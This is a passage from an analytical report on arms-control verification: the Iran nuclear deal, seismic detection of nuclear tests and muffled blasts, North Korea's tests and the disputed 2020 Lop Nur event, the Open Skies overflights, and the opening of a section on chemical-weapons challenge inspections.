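This sets a minimum level of openness. Security sets a maximum, because each side can abandon the deal. The rival could attack using what the inspectors have revealed, and the watched state could expel them and arm openly. If these options are together worth more than the deal, no division of its benefits will keep both sides in it. When the minimum is above the maximum, no level of monitoring will support a deal. If monitoring revealed nothing of military use, some deal would always be possible.

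Coe and Vaynman find the pattern in several cases. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could easily count, but Britain resisted inspections of its other forces because they would have shown how poorly stocked it was. In Iraq, the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspecting it would have helped the Americans who were trying to overthrow him. Recordings of his meetings show that he worried about this. Such evidence is valuable because a state with something to hide would also cite security as its reason for resisting inspections, and outsiders could not tell the two motives apart.

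### Does it explain Iran?

The theory explains the terms of the 2015 deal well. Inspectors watched civilian plants closely, but they had no routine access to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a weapon. Many critics called this a loophole. Coe and Vaynman answer that access to the bases could have given the United States useful targets, and that Iran might have refused any deal that included it.

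It explains much less about why the deal collapsed. Inspectors had enough access to confirm that Iran was complying, and Iran was tolerating the exposure, when a new American president decided that the terms were bad. Iran's restrictions on monitoring in 2021 also look largely like an attempt to bargain over sanctions, since it offered to hand over the camera footage if the sanctions ended.

The trade-off fits the period since June 2025 much better. Iran could quickly enrich its 60 per cent uranium to weapons grade, so other governments need to watch it more closely than in 2015. Inspections have also become more dangerous for Iran. An attacker already knew where Natanz was, but it does not know which equipment survived or where the uranium is now, and inspectors would have to establish both. Bushehr, the one site still open to them, runs on Russian fuel, so inspections there reveal little.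 The trade-off does less to explain Iran's refusal to open undamaged laboratories in Tehran, which may reflect bargaining or concealment.

Managed access, which lets a host country hide secrets unrelated to the inspection, would not solve this problem, because the location and condition of the uranium are what inspectors need to verify. A neutral monitor might help if Iran trusted it to keep the details from its enemies, but the IAEA must report to a board on which the United States sits. During a reflection period, monitors would face the same difficulty wherever a hostile power could use their records to choose what to bomb.

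Changing the material itself may be more promising. If Iran diluted its 60 per cent uranium to 3.67 per cent, as the June memorandum might have led it to do, producing each kilogram of weapon-grade uranium would take over twenty times as much work. Other governments could then accept less intrusive monitoring, and they would have less reason to attack the stock if they learned where it was.

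## Listening for nuclear tests with seismometers

A nuclear explosion is much harder to hide than a stock of uranium. Even an explosion deep underground shakes the rock strongly enough for instruments in other countries to record it, whereas Iran's most dangerous uranium would fit on a few lorries, and satellites cannot see what a lorry is carrying. A government can use a simple bomb design without testing it, as the United States did at Hiroshima, but it would struggle to trust a new compact or thermonuclear warhead it had never tested. A test ban therefore restricts weapons development at the stage that leaves the strongest signature, or physical trace.

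The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size. It has never entered into force, but its monitoring network has been running since around 2000.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

More than 10,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or above occur in an average year, so most of the work is ruling events out. Location helps a great deal because most earthquakes happen beneath the sea, where a tester would need a ship or platform and underwater microphones would pick up a blast in the water.

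Depth rules out many more events. The deepest hole ever drilled is about 12 km deep, and nuclear tests have rarely been deeper than 2 km. Seismologists can measure depth from an echo, because some of the waves travel up, bounce off the surface and follow the direct waves to distant stations. If the source is 30 km down and the waves travel at 6.5 km a second, the echo arrives about 9 seconds after the direct waves. If the source is 1 km down, the delay is about a third of a second and the echo merges with the direct signal. A long delay therefore rules out a test, but an event with no distinct echo could still be a test or an earthquake.

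Explosions and earthquakes also produce different mixes of seismic waves. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction and produces mostly compressional waves, which move the ground back and forth along the line of travel. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other and produce strong shear waves, which move the ground sideways. A high ratio of compressional to shear waves, especially at high frequencies, therefore suggests an explosion. The ratio is not conclusive, because uneven rock turns some of an explosion's energy into shear waves, and an earthquake sends out weak shear waves in some directions.

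Analysts also distinguish explosions from earthquakes by comparing two measures of size. Body-wave magnitude is based on fast vibrations, about one a second, that travel through the Earth's interior. Surface-wave magnitude is based on slower waves that travel along the surface and take about 20 seconds each. An earthquake breaks a fault that may be kilometres long, which generates slow waves more effectively than the small, sudden source of an explosion. If the two have the same body-wave magnitude, the earthquake's surface-wave magnitude is typically about one unit higher, meaning its surface waves are ten times as large. This method works well above about magnitude 4. The surface waves of smaller events are usually lost in background noise, so analysts rely mainly on compressional and shear waves recorded nearby.

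### From counting inspections to measuring earthquakes

In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries, four on each side of the Cold War, met in Geneva to work out how governments could police a test ban. This Conference of Experts proposed about 170 land stations and ten ships, which it expected to detect explosions down to about 5 kilotons, the energy of 5,000 tonnes of TNT. It also expected that 20 to 100 earthquakes of that size would go unidentified each year, and inspectors might have to visit those places. The scientists had data from only one underground nuclear test. American explosions that autumn gave weaker signals than they had assumed, so more earthquakes would resemble a 5-kiloton test than the conference had estimated.

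The governments then spent years arguing about how many inspections to allow. By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering two or three a year on its territory and the United States wanted seven. The Soviets suspected that inspectors would spy, the Americans suspected that the Soviets would cheat, and neither side could show that its number was right. The treaty of August 1963 avoided the problem by banning tests everywhere except underground.

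Meanwhile the United States had begun paying for about 120 standard seismographs in some 60 countries. Their records let seismologists compare thousands of earthquakes with known explosions, and the methods described above improved rapidly. People could now estimate the need for inspections by multiplying the number of earthquakes above a given magnitude by the share that analysts fail to identify. If a country has 200 such earthquakes a year and analysts cannot identify 5 per cent of them, ten need further investigation. If that share falls to 0.5 per cent, only one does. From 1976 an international group of scientists in Geneva also organised trial exchanges of seismic data, which became the model for today's network.

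Politicians still disagreed about how much certainty was enough. In 1999 the US Senate rejected the 1996 treaty by 51 votes to 48, partly because of doubts about detecting Russian and Chinese tests, according to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from the German foreign-policy institute SWP.

### The International Monitoring System

When complete, the treaty's network will have 337 facilities: 170 seismic stations, 11 hydroacoustic stations that detect sound in the oceans, 60 infrasound stations that detect very low-pitched sound in the air, 80 radionuclide stations that sample the air for radioactive material, and 16 laboratories that analyse the samples. In February 2026, 307 were certified and operating, according to the treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO (2026).

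The radionuclide stations are necessary because a large chemical explosion can look like a nuclear one on a seismograph. Nuclear fission produces radioactive forms of xenon, a gas that can leak out through cracks in the rock. If wind carries the xenon to a station, it is good evidence that the blast was nuclear, once scientists have ruled out releases from reactors and medical isotope factories. One of the most useful forms of xenon has a half-life of about five days, so the evidence soon fades.

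Fifty primary seismic stations do most of the detecting, and the other 120 stations help to locate and measure the events. Kitov (2026) explains in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* that in the finished network, every point on the continents should have at least three primary stations within 20 degrees, or about 2,200 km. Many stations are arrays of sensors spread over several kilometres. When software aligns and adds their recordings, the signal grows stronger while random noise partly cancels. The gain is roughly the square root of the number of sensors, so 16 sensors can improve the signal-to-noise ratio fourfold, though somewhat less in practice.

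A program flags the possible arrival of a seismic wave when the average signal over a short window rises well above the average over a longer one. Other software in Vienna works out which arrivals at different stations came from the same event, and analysts then review the resulting list of events. According to Kitov, only about 60 per cent of the events in the final bulletin began as entries on the automatic list, and analysts find the rest in other ways.

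Every participating state can receive the raw data as well as the bulletins, so a small country with no satellites can check an accusation against the same recordings as a great power. In North Korea, by contrast, the IAEA's case for a special inspection depended on satellite images that the United States chose to share. The network still needs the cooperation of the countries that host its stations. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish research institute PISM, mentions a 2020 US government report that China had been blocking the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors.

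### From magnitude to yield

For hard rock like that at the old Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, seismologists relate the size of the signal to the size of the explosion by

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

where m is the body-wave magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so a 1-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 4.45. Ten kilotons gives 5.2, and 500 tonnes gives about 4.2. The CTBTO says its network can currently identify explosions from about 500 tonnes upwards. The treaty itself has no lower limit, since it forbids any explosion with a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. There is thus a range of forbidden explosions that the network cannot be relied on to identify.

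Yield estimates are rough, because an error of only 0.2 in the magnitude changes the estimate by a factor of almost two. The constant in the formula that converts magnitude to yield also depends on local geology. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, and American officials later accused the Soviet Union of exceeding this limit. They had initially relied on a formula from Nevada, where hot rock deep below the test site weakens the waves. Kazakhstan sits on colder rock, and an explosion of the same yield there registers perhaps 0.35 of a unit higher. Using the Nevada formula made Soviet tests look about three times as large as they were. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's site with instruments placed nearby, which helped to settle the dispute. The limit entered into force in 1990.

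### Muffling a blast in a cavity

A bomb buried tightly in rock crushes the rock around it and sends out a strong wave. If the bomb hangs in the middle of a large enough cavity, the gas spreads out before it reaches the wall, and the pressure is low enough for the rock to spring back without breaking. The resulting waves are much weaker, an effect seismologists call decoupling.

*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), drawing on a 2012 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, says the greatest reduction on record was 70-fold, in an American test in salt. Liang describes this as a reduction in the measured yield. If so, a 1-kiloton explosion would look like one of about 14 tonnes, and its magnitude would fall by 0.75 × log 70, or about 1.4, from 4.45 to 3.07. If the factor of 70 applied to the height of the waves instead, the magnitude would fall by log 70,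 or about 1.85. Either way, the event would be well below the network's threshold.

Muffling also makes a test harder to distinguish from natural events. Earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so there are about 24 times as many above magnitude 3.07 as above 4.45.

A cavity large enough to hide a nuclear test is difficult to dig. Kitov gives a radius of roughly 20 metres for a cavity that could hide 1 kiloton. A sphere of that size has a volume of about 33,500 cubic metres. In granite, the tester would have to remove some 89,000 tonnes of rock, or about 3,500 loads for a 25-tonne lorry, and either hide it from satellites or pass it off as waste from a working mine. The ceiling, 40 metres across and hundreds of metres underground, must not collapse. The volume needed is proportional to the yield, so hiding 10 kilotons equally well would mean removing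 nearly 900,000 tonnes of rock to make a cavity 86 metres across.

Salt is easier, because water dissolves it and thick layers seal in the gas. But the tester has to dispose of the brine, and suitable salt deposits exist only in some places. In hard rock, Liang reports, the reduction is only 20- to 40-fold. Gas may also escape through cracks, and Kitov points out that it could reveal a test that no seismometer had detected. The American salt test of 1966 used a cavity left by a nuclear explosion about fourteen times as powerful, a method unavailable to anyone trying to hide their testing.

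A long tunnel is more practical than a sphere. Chemical explosions in such spaces have produced seismic signals about five to ten times smaller, and if that also holds for a nuclear device, a 1-kiloton test would look like 100 to 200 tonnes, still below the 500-tonne threshold. But the tester cannot know the reduction in advance. A 5-kiloton blast would look like 71 tonnes if the cavity muffled it 70-fold, but like 1 kiloton if the reduction were only fivefold.

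Seismologists can also detect events below the normal threshold. Two events at nearly the same place produce nearly identical signals at a given station, so software can search the noise for close matches to an earlier recording. Kitov says this lowers the detection threshold by an order of magnitude. Liang cites an estimate by two researchers at the American weapons laboratory in Livermore that the network could detect underground explosions of a few tonnes or less at known test sites, where recordings of old explosions serve as templates. Even if the network detected so weak a signal, analysts might be unable to tell what had caused it. A tester who moved elsewhere to avoid the templates would have to build a new site in view of satellites.

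Small hidden tests can still be useful to a weapons programme. Liang reports that tests below 100 tonnes could help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons, and that tests of up to a kiloton could help improve more advanced designs. The network is therefore much better at stopping a country from testing large weapons than at enforcing a ban on all nuclear explosions.

### North Korea's tests and the Kara Sea event

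Inspectors found in the 1990s that North Korea had breached its safeguards agreement. The country has since carried out six nuclear tests. The network detected all of them, according to another statement by the CTBTO (2026). The magnitudes below are from the US Geological Survey, and the yields were calculated from them with the formula for Kazakhstan.

| Test | Magnitude | Yield from the formula |
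|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 4.3 | 0.6 kilotons |
| May 2009 | 4.7 | 2 kilotons |
| February 2013 | 5.1 | 7 kilotons |
| January 2016 | 5.1 | 7 kilotons |
| September 2016 | 5.3 | 14 kilotons |
| September 2017 | 6.3 | 290 kilotons |

These yields are only a guide, since nobody has calibrated the formula for this mountain. For the last test, the CTBTO's magnitude of about 6.1 would give 160 kilotons, and Yeni Şafak's *North Korea nuclear tests reactivated dormant faults* reports an estimate of 100 to 250. The detection of the first test is the most impressive, because the network was only partly built and the explosion was so weak that outsiders concluded the bomb had largely failed. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada picked up xenon that matched a release from North Korea. But no station found any after the larger test of 2009, so a lack of radioactive gas does not show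 that an explosion was chemical.

North Korea announced its tests, so they show what the network can detect, but not how well it can detect tests that a country tries to hide. They have also made future monitoring there harder. The study that Yeni Şafak describes, published in *Science* in September 2026, counted 1,399 small earthquakes around the test mountain between 2008 and 2025, and they grew more frequent after the last test. The Russian news site RTVI reports that the researchers say these tremors make it harder to tell explosions from natural movements.

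An event in Russia raised the possibility of the opposite error, a false alarm. On 16 August 1997 seismometers recorded a magnitude of about 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its test site. Satellites had detected activity at the site, some early readings of the seismic data suggested an explosion, and American officials asked Moscow for an explanation. Newspapers were reporting the suspicion by late August.

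Seismologists then used recordings from Scandinavia and elsewhere to place the event under the floor of the Kara Sea, about 130 km from the test site. They also found a smaller shock a few hours later, as often happens after an earthquake, and shear waves too strong for an explosion. In the autumn a panel advising the CIA agreed that it had not been a nuclear test. The formula gives a yield of only about 50 tonnes for an explosion of that magnitude, a tenth of what the network is now expected to identify. The analysis worked because several good stations were close enough, and because seismologists outside government could use the recordings to challenge the first interpretation. It still took weeks, and an innocent government was under suspicion during that time.

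### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had secretly carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and muffled it. Eleven days later his colleague Christopher Yeaw said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 about 720 km away at Lop Nur, China's test site. He saw very little possibility that it was anything but a single explosion, and said the data did not fit an earthquake or mining, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), a Californian earthquake-preparedness body, gives magnitudes between 4.9 and 6.5 for ten known tests at Lop Nur in the 1990s.

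China called the charge groundless and a pretext for new American tests, which President Trump had ordered in October 2025. In an interview posted by the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), its ambassador in Vienna relied on the CTBTO's first statement. In that statement the organization's head, Robert Floyd, said the network had found nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the day of the alleged explosion. On 17 February Floyd added that the network had recorded two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 Universal Time. Both were far smaller than a 500-tonne explosion, and nobody could confidently determine their cause from these data alone. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why Floyd had not mentioned them earlier. The two statements are compatible, since the first answered reports of explosions in the hundreds of tonnes,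 but the delay made the CTBTO look less certain than it was.

Analysts at NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, found the same signal and estimated a yield of 3 to 15 tonnes if it came from an unmuffled explosion. The formula gives about 5 tonnes for magnitude 2.75. NORSAR's Ben Dando says in OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) that the compressional waves were strong relative to the shear waves, which fits an explosion. But NORSAR had a usable signal from only one station, and an earthquake can look like this from one direction. In a press release that Liang quotes, NORSAR said it "cannot confirm or refute" the claim.

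A single array can estimate the direction of a signal and, from the delay between its compressional and shear waves, the distance to its source. At 720 km the delay is roughly 70 seconds. An error of one second in the delay shifts the estimated location by about 10 km, and an error of 5 degrees in direction shifts it by about 63 km. The two locations Floyd gave are 59 km apart, and Osugi puts them well over 100 km from the test site. NORSAR pointed out that one station could not fix the exact location, so the data don't establish that the events occurred at Lop Nur, where Yeaw placed them, but don't rule it out either.

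The SWP paper makes a stronger case for a test. It treats the second event as the collapse of the cavity after the explosion and places both events beneath the test site. This is possible only if both published locations are wrong by more than 100 km. The paper also argues that if muffling reduced the signal 20- to 40-fold, the real yield was 200 to 400 tonnes, which would be too large for a permitted experiment and so suggests a nuclear explosion. This argument is partly circular, because the large yield follows only if one assumes that somebody muffled the blast. Without that assumption, ten tonnes of ordinary explosive would be enough to produce the signal. SWP calls the evidence inconclusive but thinks Germany should take the accusation seriously, given the construction at Lop Nur and China's failure to offer a convincing explanation.

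Further searches have not settled it. Kitov used the template method to search the network's data again for 21 to 23 June, over a wide area around Lop Nur, and found 30 small events, only one of which was already in the official bulletin. Most of the 30 occurred during open-pit mines' working hours. No analyst has reviewed the new ones, and Kitov does not identify any of them as the alleged test. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, found that satellite pictures neither support nor disprove the charge. An expert quoted in Stone (2026), *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing*, says that nothing in the published signal is uniquely explosive, uniquely nuclear or uniquely from the test site. That seems right on the public evidence. The United States may have secret evidence that would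 change this assessment, but it has not released any.

On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its detection of muffled blasts, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*. The results may help with future events, but they cannot supply recordings of the 2020 signal from stations that did not pick it up.

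### On-site inspection, and why nobody can request one

In such cases, any member of the treaty could request an on-site inspection, citing the network's data or its own. The treaty's 51-member executive council would have to decide within four days. Approval would require at least 30 votes in favour, so 22 members could block an inspection by voting against it or abstaining. Inspectors would arrive within six days of the request and could search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, no more than 50 km across in any direction.

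Inspectors would fly over the area looking for fresh tracks and collapsed ground, and set out portable seismometers to record aftershocks. They would also test soil gases for xenon and argon-37, which forms when neutrons from an explosion strike calcium in the rock and has a half-life of 35 days. If they found something suspicious, the council could let them drill for radioactive debris. The inspection could last up to 130 days, and the host could use managed access to protect unrelated secrets.

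A circle of 1,000 square kilometres has a radius of about 18 km, so this procedure needs a fairly accurate starting location. The two published locations for the 2020 event are too far apart to fit in one inspection area. An accuser with better information could still ask to inspect a particular tunnel at Lop Nur.

None of this is available yet, because the treaty enters into force only when all 44 specified states have ratified it. According to SWP, 35 have done so. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The rule ensures that the treaty can't take effect without every important state, but it also gives each of the 44 a veto. The United States, which accused China in the 2020 case, and China itself are both among the states blocking inspections. Even if inspectors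 could go now, the xenon and argon would have decayed, and they would have to drill at the right spot for longer-lived traces.

Osugi suggests that if the treaty had been in force, China could also have avoided suspicion by announcing large chemical explosions in advance. That voluntary measure covers only blasts of 300 tonnes or more, so it would not have applied to a ten-tonne chemical explosion. Countries can agree to visits without a treaty, but China and Russia declined when the Biden administration invited observers from the other nuclear powers to the Nevada test site.

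Under the treaty, the CTBTO supplies data and analysis, and the member states decide what an event was, as they would even with inspectors on the ground. SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, a chapter from a 1980s book on verification, notes that a suspicious pattern on a seismograph is at best a reason to look further, and that the assessment that follows is far more subjective.

### What the instruments record about people

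The network collects almost no information about individuals. UNIDIR and VERTIC contrast seismic monitoring, which is used to find one particular kind of information, with video cameras, which are used to find any activity that might break a treaty. A seismometer beside a road registers a passing lorry, but it cannot identify the driver. Close study of Kitov's 30 events reveals roughly when mines in part of western China blast rock, which gives some idea of what the data show about daily life. Countries also use the recordings for tsunami warnings, and biologists use the network's underwater microphones to follow whales.

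This privacy depends on a strong enough signal. When a test is too small or too well muffled for the network to detect, governments use other evidence. Stone lists pictures of a containment vessel before its installation, radioactive traces collected by aircraft, and intercepted conversations among Chinese weapons scientists. Intercepting conversations is surveillance of people, even if it covers only a small group of specialists.

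A reflection period could follow the test ban's example by forbidding an early step that can be detected, as a nuclear test can with seismometers. A nuclear test is not itself a catastrophe, so detecting one after the fact still leaves time to respond before the tester has an arsenal. This kind of monitoring would be of little use against an irreversible step that needed no detectable test beforehand.

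## The Open Skies overflights

Under the Treaty on Open Skies, members may fly over any part of each other's territory and photograph whatever is in the open. This is closer to general observation than any other method in arms control. A seismic network, by comparison, monitors whole countries for one kind of event.

At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them. *Open Skies* (Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues, 2004) describes the aim as deterring surprise attacks and removing the suspicion of them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021), the Soviet Union refused because it considered the flights espionage and thought the United States had more to gain. It was probably right about the second point,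 since its bases were far more secret than American ones. In 1956, American U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union anyway. After the Soviets shot one down in 1960, Eisenhower called such flights necessary in the absence of an open skies agreement, according to the U.S. State Department's *U2 incident*.

President George H. W. Bush revived the proposal in 1989, partly to test Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness, and extended it to both countries' allies. Governments signed the treaty in March 1992, but Russia ratified it only in 2001 because its armed forces feared espionage and its president and parliament were deadlocked for years. In the meantime, the participating countries practised with about 400 trial flights. The treaty entered into force on 1 January 2002 and eventually had 34 members.

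### How a flight works

Each member must accept a set number of flights a year and may not make more than it accepts. *Cooperative transparency* (Spitzer, 2019) gives quotas of 42 flights for the United States and 42 for Russia and Belarus together. Germany, Ukraine and five other countries had 12 each. No country may use more than half its quota on one other member.

The *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992) requires observers to give at least 72 hours' notice before they arrive. The cameras stay covered on the flight into the host country, and the crew can remove the covers only from outside the aircraft, so nobody can take pictures before the agreed flight. The host checks the covers and may inspect the cameras. It can also insist on supplying its own aircraft.

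Observers disclose their planned route only after they reach the airfield. The route may include any point in the country, even a military base in closed airspace, but it must stay at least 10 km from the border of any country outside the treaty. The host country has four hours to accept the plan or propose changes, for example because of bad weather, but it can't put any place off limits. The flight starts at least 24 hours after the observers hand over the plan. The aircraft may not circle over any one place.

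On most flights, the host has two monitors and an interpreter aboard, plus a monitor for each sensor station. The aircraft may not carry equipment for intercepting radio signals, and the crew may not transmit pictures during the flight. Afterwards both sides watch the sealing, processing and copying of the film or digital data. Each gets a set of images, and any other treaty member can buy a set.

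### What a 30-centimetre image shows

The treaty limits optical cameras to a ground resolution of 30 cm, which means that two objects closer together than that should blur into one. For a digital camera, this is roughly the width of ground that one pixel covers:

ground width of a pixel = pixel width on the sensor × height / focal length

According to Spitzer, the camera on Germany's new aircraft has pixels 4.6 thousandths of a millimetre wide and lenses of 23 to 90 mm. Each pixel covers about 31 cm of ground with a 23 mm lens at 1,550 metres, and 30 cm with a 90 mm lens at 5,870 metres. Flying at half the height would halve the width each pixel covers and reveal much more detail. Members therefore test each type of camera to establish its minimum flying height, and the host's monitors check the altitude during the flight.

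A tank 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide covers about 23 by 12 pixels at this resolution. An analyst can tell it from a lorry, but Spitzer says the picture will not show the tank's antenna. A car covers about 15 by 6 pixels. A standing adult seen from directly above is perhaps 50 cm across and 30 cm deep, or one or two pixels. A long shadow might reveal that somebody is there, but a face would fill less than one pixel even if the person were looking straight up.

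The treaty also allows infrared cameras with a resolution of 50 cm and radar with a resolution of 3 metres. Infrared can show which vehicles have warm engines. Radar works at night and through cloud, but at that resolution it shows little that is smaller than buildings, airports and ships.

Negotiators chose these limits to protect military secrets. Dunay and colleagues explain that observers were supposed to be able to identify major weapon systems reliably but not analyse them in detail. The limits protect ordinary people's privacy as a side effect, and they protect individuals better than groups. Their book lists refugee camps and illegal border traffic among the things the images could reveal, and a government could harm the people in a camp without knowing any of their names.

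### Why the flights do not track people

Coarse pictures alone do not protect privacy if somebody takes them continuously. In 2020 the police in Baltimore tested aircraft that circled the city for hours and photographed most of it every second. People appeared only as dots, but analysts could follow a dot from a crime scene to a house. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that running the programme without warrants was unconstitutional.

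Open Skies flights can't do this because they are rare and the aircraft can't circle. Germany's high-altitude cameras photograph a strip about 10 km wide, and the longest flight allowed from the main airfield near Moscow was 5,500 km. That flight would cover about 55,000 square kilometres, or about 0.3 per cent of Russia. Even 42 flights of that length a year, with no overlap and no cloud, would cover only about 14 per cent of the country, so a given place would be photographed once every seven years on average. Observers choose routes over military sites, so most villages would be photographed less often.

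The notice period also protects residents, since the host government can announce the flight to them, but it gives violators time to hide or move equipment. Spitzer points out that 24 hours is long enough to cover sensitive equipment, and a lorry could carry it far away in that time. Flights are therefore much better at finding things that nobody can move or hide in a day.

Sharing the images lets the host see exactly what the observers learned. It also lets dozens of governments obtain pictures of the same town, but the low resolution makes this much safer than it would be if the pictures identified people.

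During a reflection period, inspectors could use similar flights to look for undeclared sites, which is the hardest part of checking a declaration. The flights would be useful if the forbidden step needed a large launch complex, as settling space probably would, but much less useful for finding a laboratory or an enrichment plant inside an ordinary warehouse.

### What the flights contributed

Members of the Open Skies Treaty had made 1,500 flights by October 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service. NATO countries agreed not to fly over each other and concentrated on Russia and Belarus. Russia made 42 flights a year over NATO countries, including seven over the United States in 2017.

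The images helped inspectors prepare for visits under the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and aircraft. After Russia suspended that treaty in 2007, flights still let other countries look at its bases. Trial flights in the 1990s had provided information about Russian equipment moved east of the Urals, where the 1990 treaty did not allow inspections. Other flights photographed chemical weapons stores.

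Members can also invite extra flights. Ukraine did so in 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea, and the flights helped monitor activity along the border with Russia. In December 2018, after Russia had seized three Ukrainian naval vessels, an American aircraft made another such flight over Ukraine with observers from several allied countries. Members keep the pictures confidential, so outsiders can't judge how much they influenced governments.

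### Kaliningrad and the Georgian border

In June 2014 Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad to 500 km. Kaliningrad is a Russian region between Poland and Lithuania that contains a naval port and missiles able to carry nuclear warheads. Russia claimed that one flight could still photograph up to 98 per cent of it. The region covers about 15,000 square kilometres, so a camera that photographs a strip 10 km wide would cover only a third of it in 500 km. Spitzer thinks a wide-angle camera could cover the whole region in one flight only in rare, almost cloudless conditions, but that observers who knew where the military sites were could photograph most of them in good weather. The limit therefore hindered the search for unknown sites more than it hindered checks on known ones.

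The other main dispute was about the rule against flying within 10 km of a border with a non-member. After its war with Georgia in 2008, Russia recognised the breakaway regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent, and from 2010 it used the rule to refuse flights near its border with them. The other members said the rule did not apply, because they regarded both regions as part of Georgia, a treaty member. Aircraft could still photograph most of the strip from outside it, so little coverage was lost. But Georgia responded in 2012 by banning flights with Russian participation. In 2018 the quarrel stopped every member's regular flights for a year, because the commission that runs the treaty decides by consensus and a single member could block them.

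The United States, like Russia, restricted access. It did not complete the arrangements for flights over some of its islands, including Guam, until 2016. Russia invited flights over Crimea after the annexation, but the other members declined because accepting would have implied that Crimea was Russian. As a result, nobody used the treaty to photograph the naval base at Sevastopol.

### The American and Russian exits

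In May 2020 the Trump administration gave the required six months' notice that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty. It cited Russian violations and argued that satellites could provide the same images faster and more cheaply, according to TRT World's *US says it's pulling out of Open Skies surveillance treaty*. Sixteen former European military and defence officials asked it to reconsider. The withdrawal took effect on 22 November, and in May 2021 the Biden administration told Russia that the United States would not rejoin.

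Russia had asked the remaining members to promise not to share their pictures of Russia with the United States, and it was not satisfied with their answers. President Putin signed the withdrawal law on 7 June 2021, as Isachenkov (2021) reported in *Putin confirms Russian exit from Open Skies Treaty*. Russia left the treaty that December, two months before it invaded Ukraine.

The treaty still operates among the other members. Germany planned a flight over Bosnia and Herzegovina for May 2026, according to Avaz's *Najavljen promatrački let nad Bosnom i Hercegovinom po Ugovoru „Otvoreno nebo“*. RTV Slon's *Od 7. do 11. septembra promatrački let iznad BiH* reported that Romania planned another for September, with partners including Spain and Portugal. These flights keep crews and procedures in use, but they can't cover the two countries whose forces were the main reason for the treaty. In November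 2026 the Russian state agency RIA Novosti relayed a Financial Times report that European officials were willing to discuss restoring Cold War methods of preventing conflict, such as Open Skies.

### Whether satellites made the flights redundant

Most analysts agreed in 1992 that Washington would learn little from the flights that it could not learn from its satellites. Satellites need no permission, and the country below gets no 24-hour warning of their route. The best commercial satellite images had a resolution of 60 cm in 2004, but by 2019 some matched the treaty's 30 cm. Senator Tom Cotton said the treaty was as irrelevant as a "cassette deck".

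Defenders replied that most members had no observation satellites. The former secretary of state George Shultz argued that the flights were the only way for these countries to get timely overhead pictures of what worried them. Flights could also be cheaper than satellite images. Germany paid about €50,000 to rent a Swedish aircraft for one flight, which could photograph 30 to 50 military sites, or roughly €1,000 to €1,700 a site before salaries. A single satellite image could cost several thousand dollars at short notice. Owning an aircraft can remove this advantage. Germany's own aircraft cost about €120 million, which is €500,000 a flight if it flies 12 times a year for 20 years.

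Aircraft can also fly below clouds that would block a satellite's view, and their images are easier to trust. In April 2014 NATO published commercial satellite pictures of Russian forces near Ukraine, and a Russian officer claimed they were from the previous summer. The company that took the pictures confirmed the dates, but doubters had to rely on the company's word. With Open Skies images, the observed country's inspectors watch the pictures being taken and copied. This advantage applies mainly to disputes between governments, because the images are confidential.

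The satellite argument was therefore strong for the United States and much weaker for Finland or the Baltic states. It grew stronger in the months before the invasion of Ukraine, when news outlets published commercial satellite images of the Russian build-up. Some European governments still doubted that Russia would attack. More photographs would probably not have persuaded them, because they could already see Russia's forces but were unsure of its intentions.

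Replacing the flights with satellites also removes the limits the members agreed on. A country observed by satellite gets no copy of the images and has no say over their resolution, and the satellite may return every day. A reflection period that used satellites to look for forbidden sites would need new rules on the resolution and frequency of images. Those rules would be harder to enforce than the limits on flights, where the host's monitors can read the aircraft's altimeter.

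## Challenge inspections of chemical and military sites

Aerial photographs reveal little about a chemical plant, because a factory that makes nerve agent can look much like one that makes pesticide. The two products are chemically related and can share raw materials and equipment. Inspectors have to go inside to tell the factories apart, and the owner may have legitimate secrets there.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans its 193 members from developing, making, keeping or using chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, routinely inspects declared sites, including civilian plants that handle certain listed chemicals. A member that suspects a breach anywhere else in another member's territory can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to the suspected site.

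### Who can demand one, and who can stop it

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member state request an inspection of any facility or location in another. The requesting state must explain its suspicion to the OPCW's director-general and 41-state Executive Council. The director-general then notifies the state to be inspected at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive.

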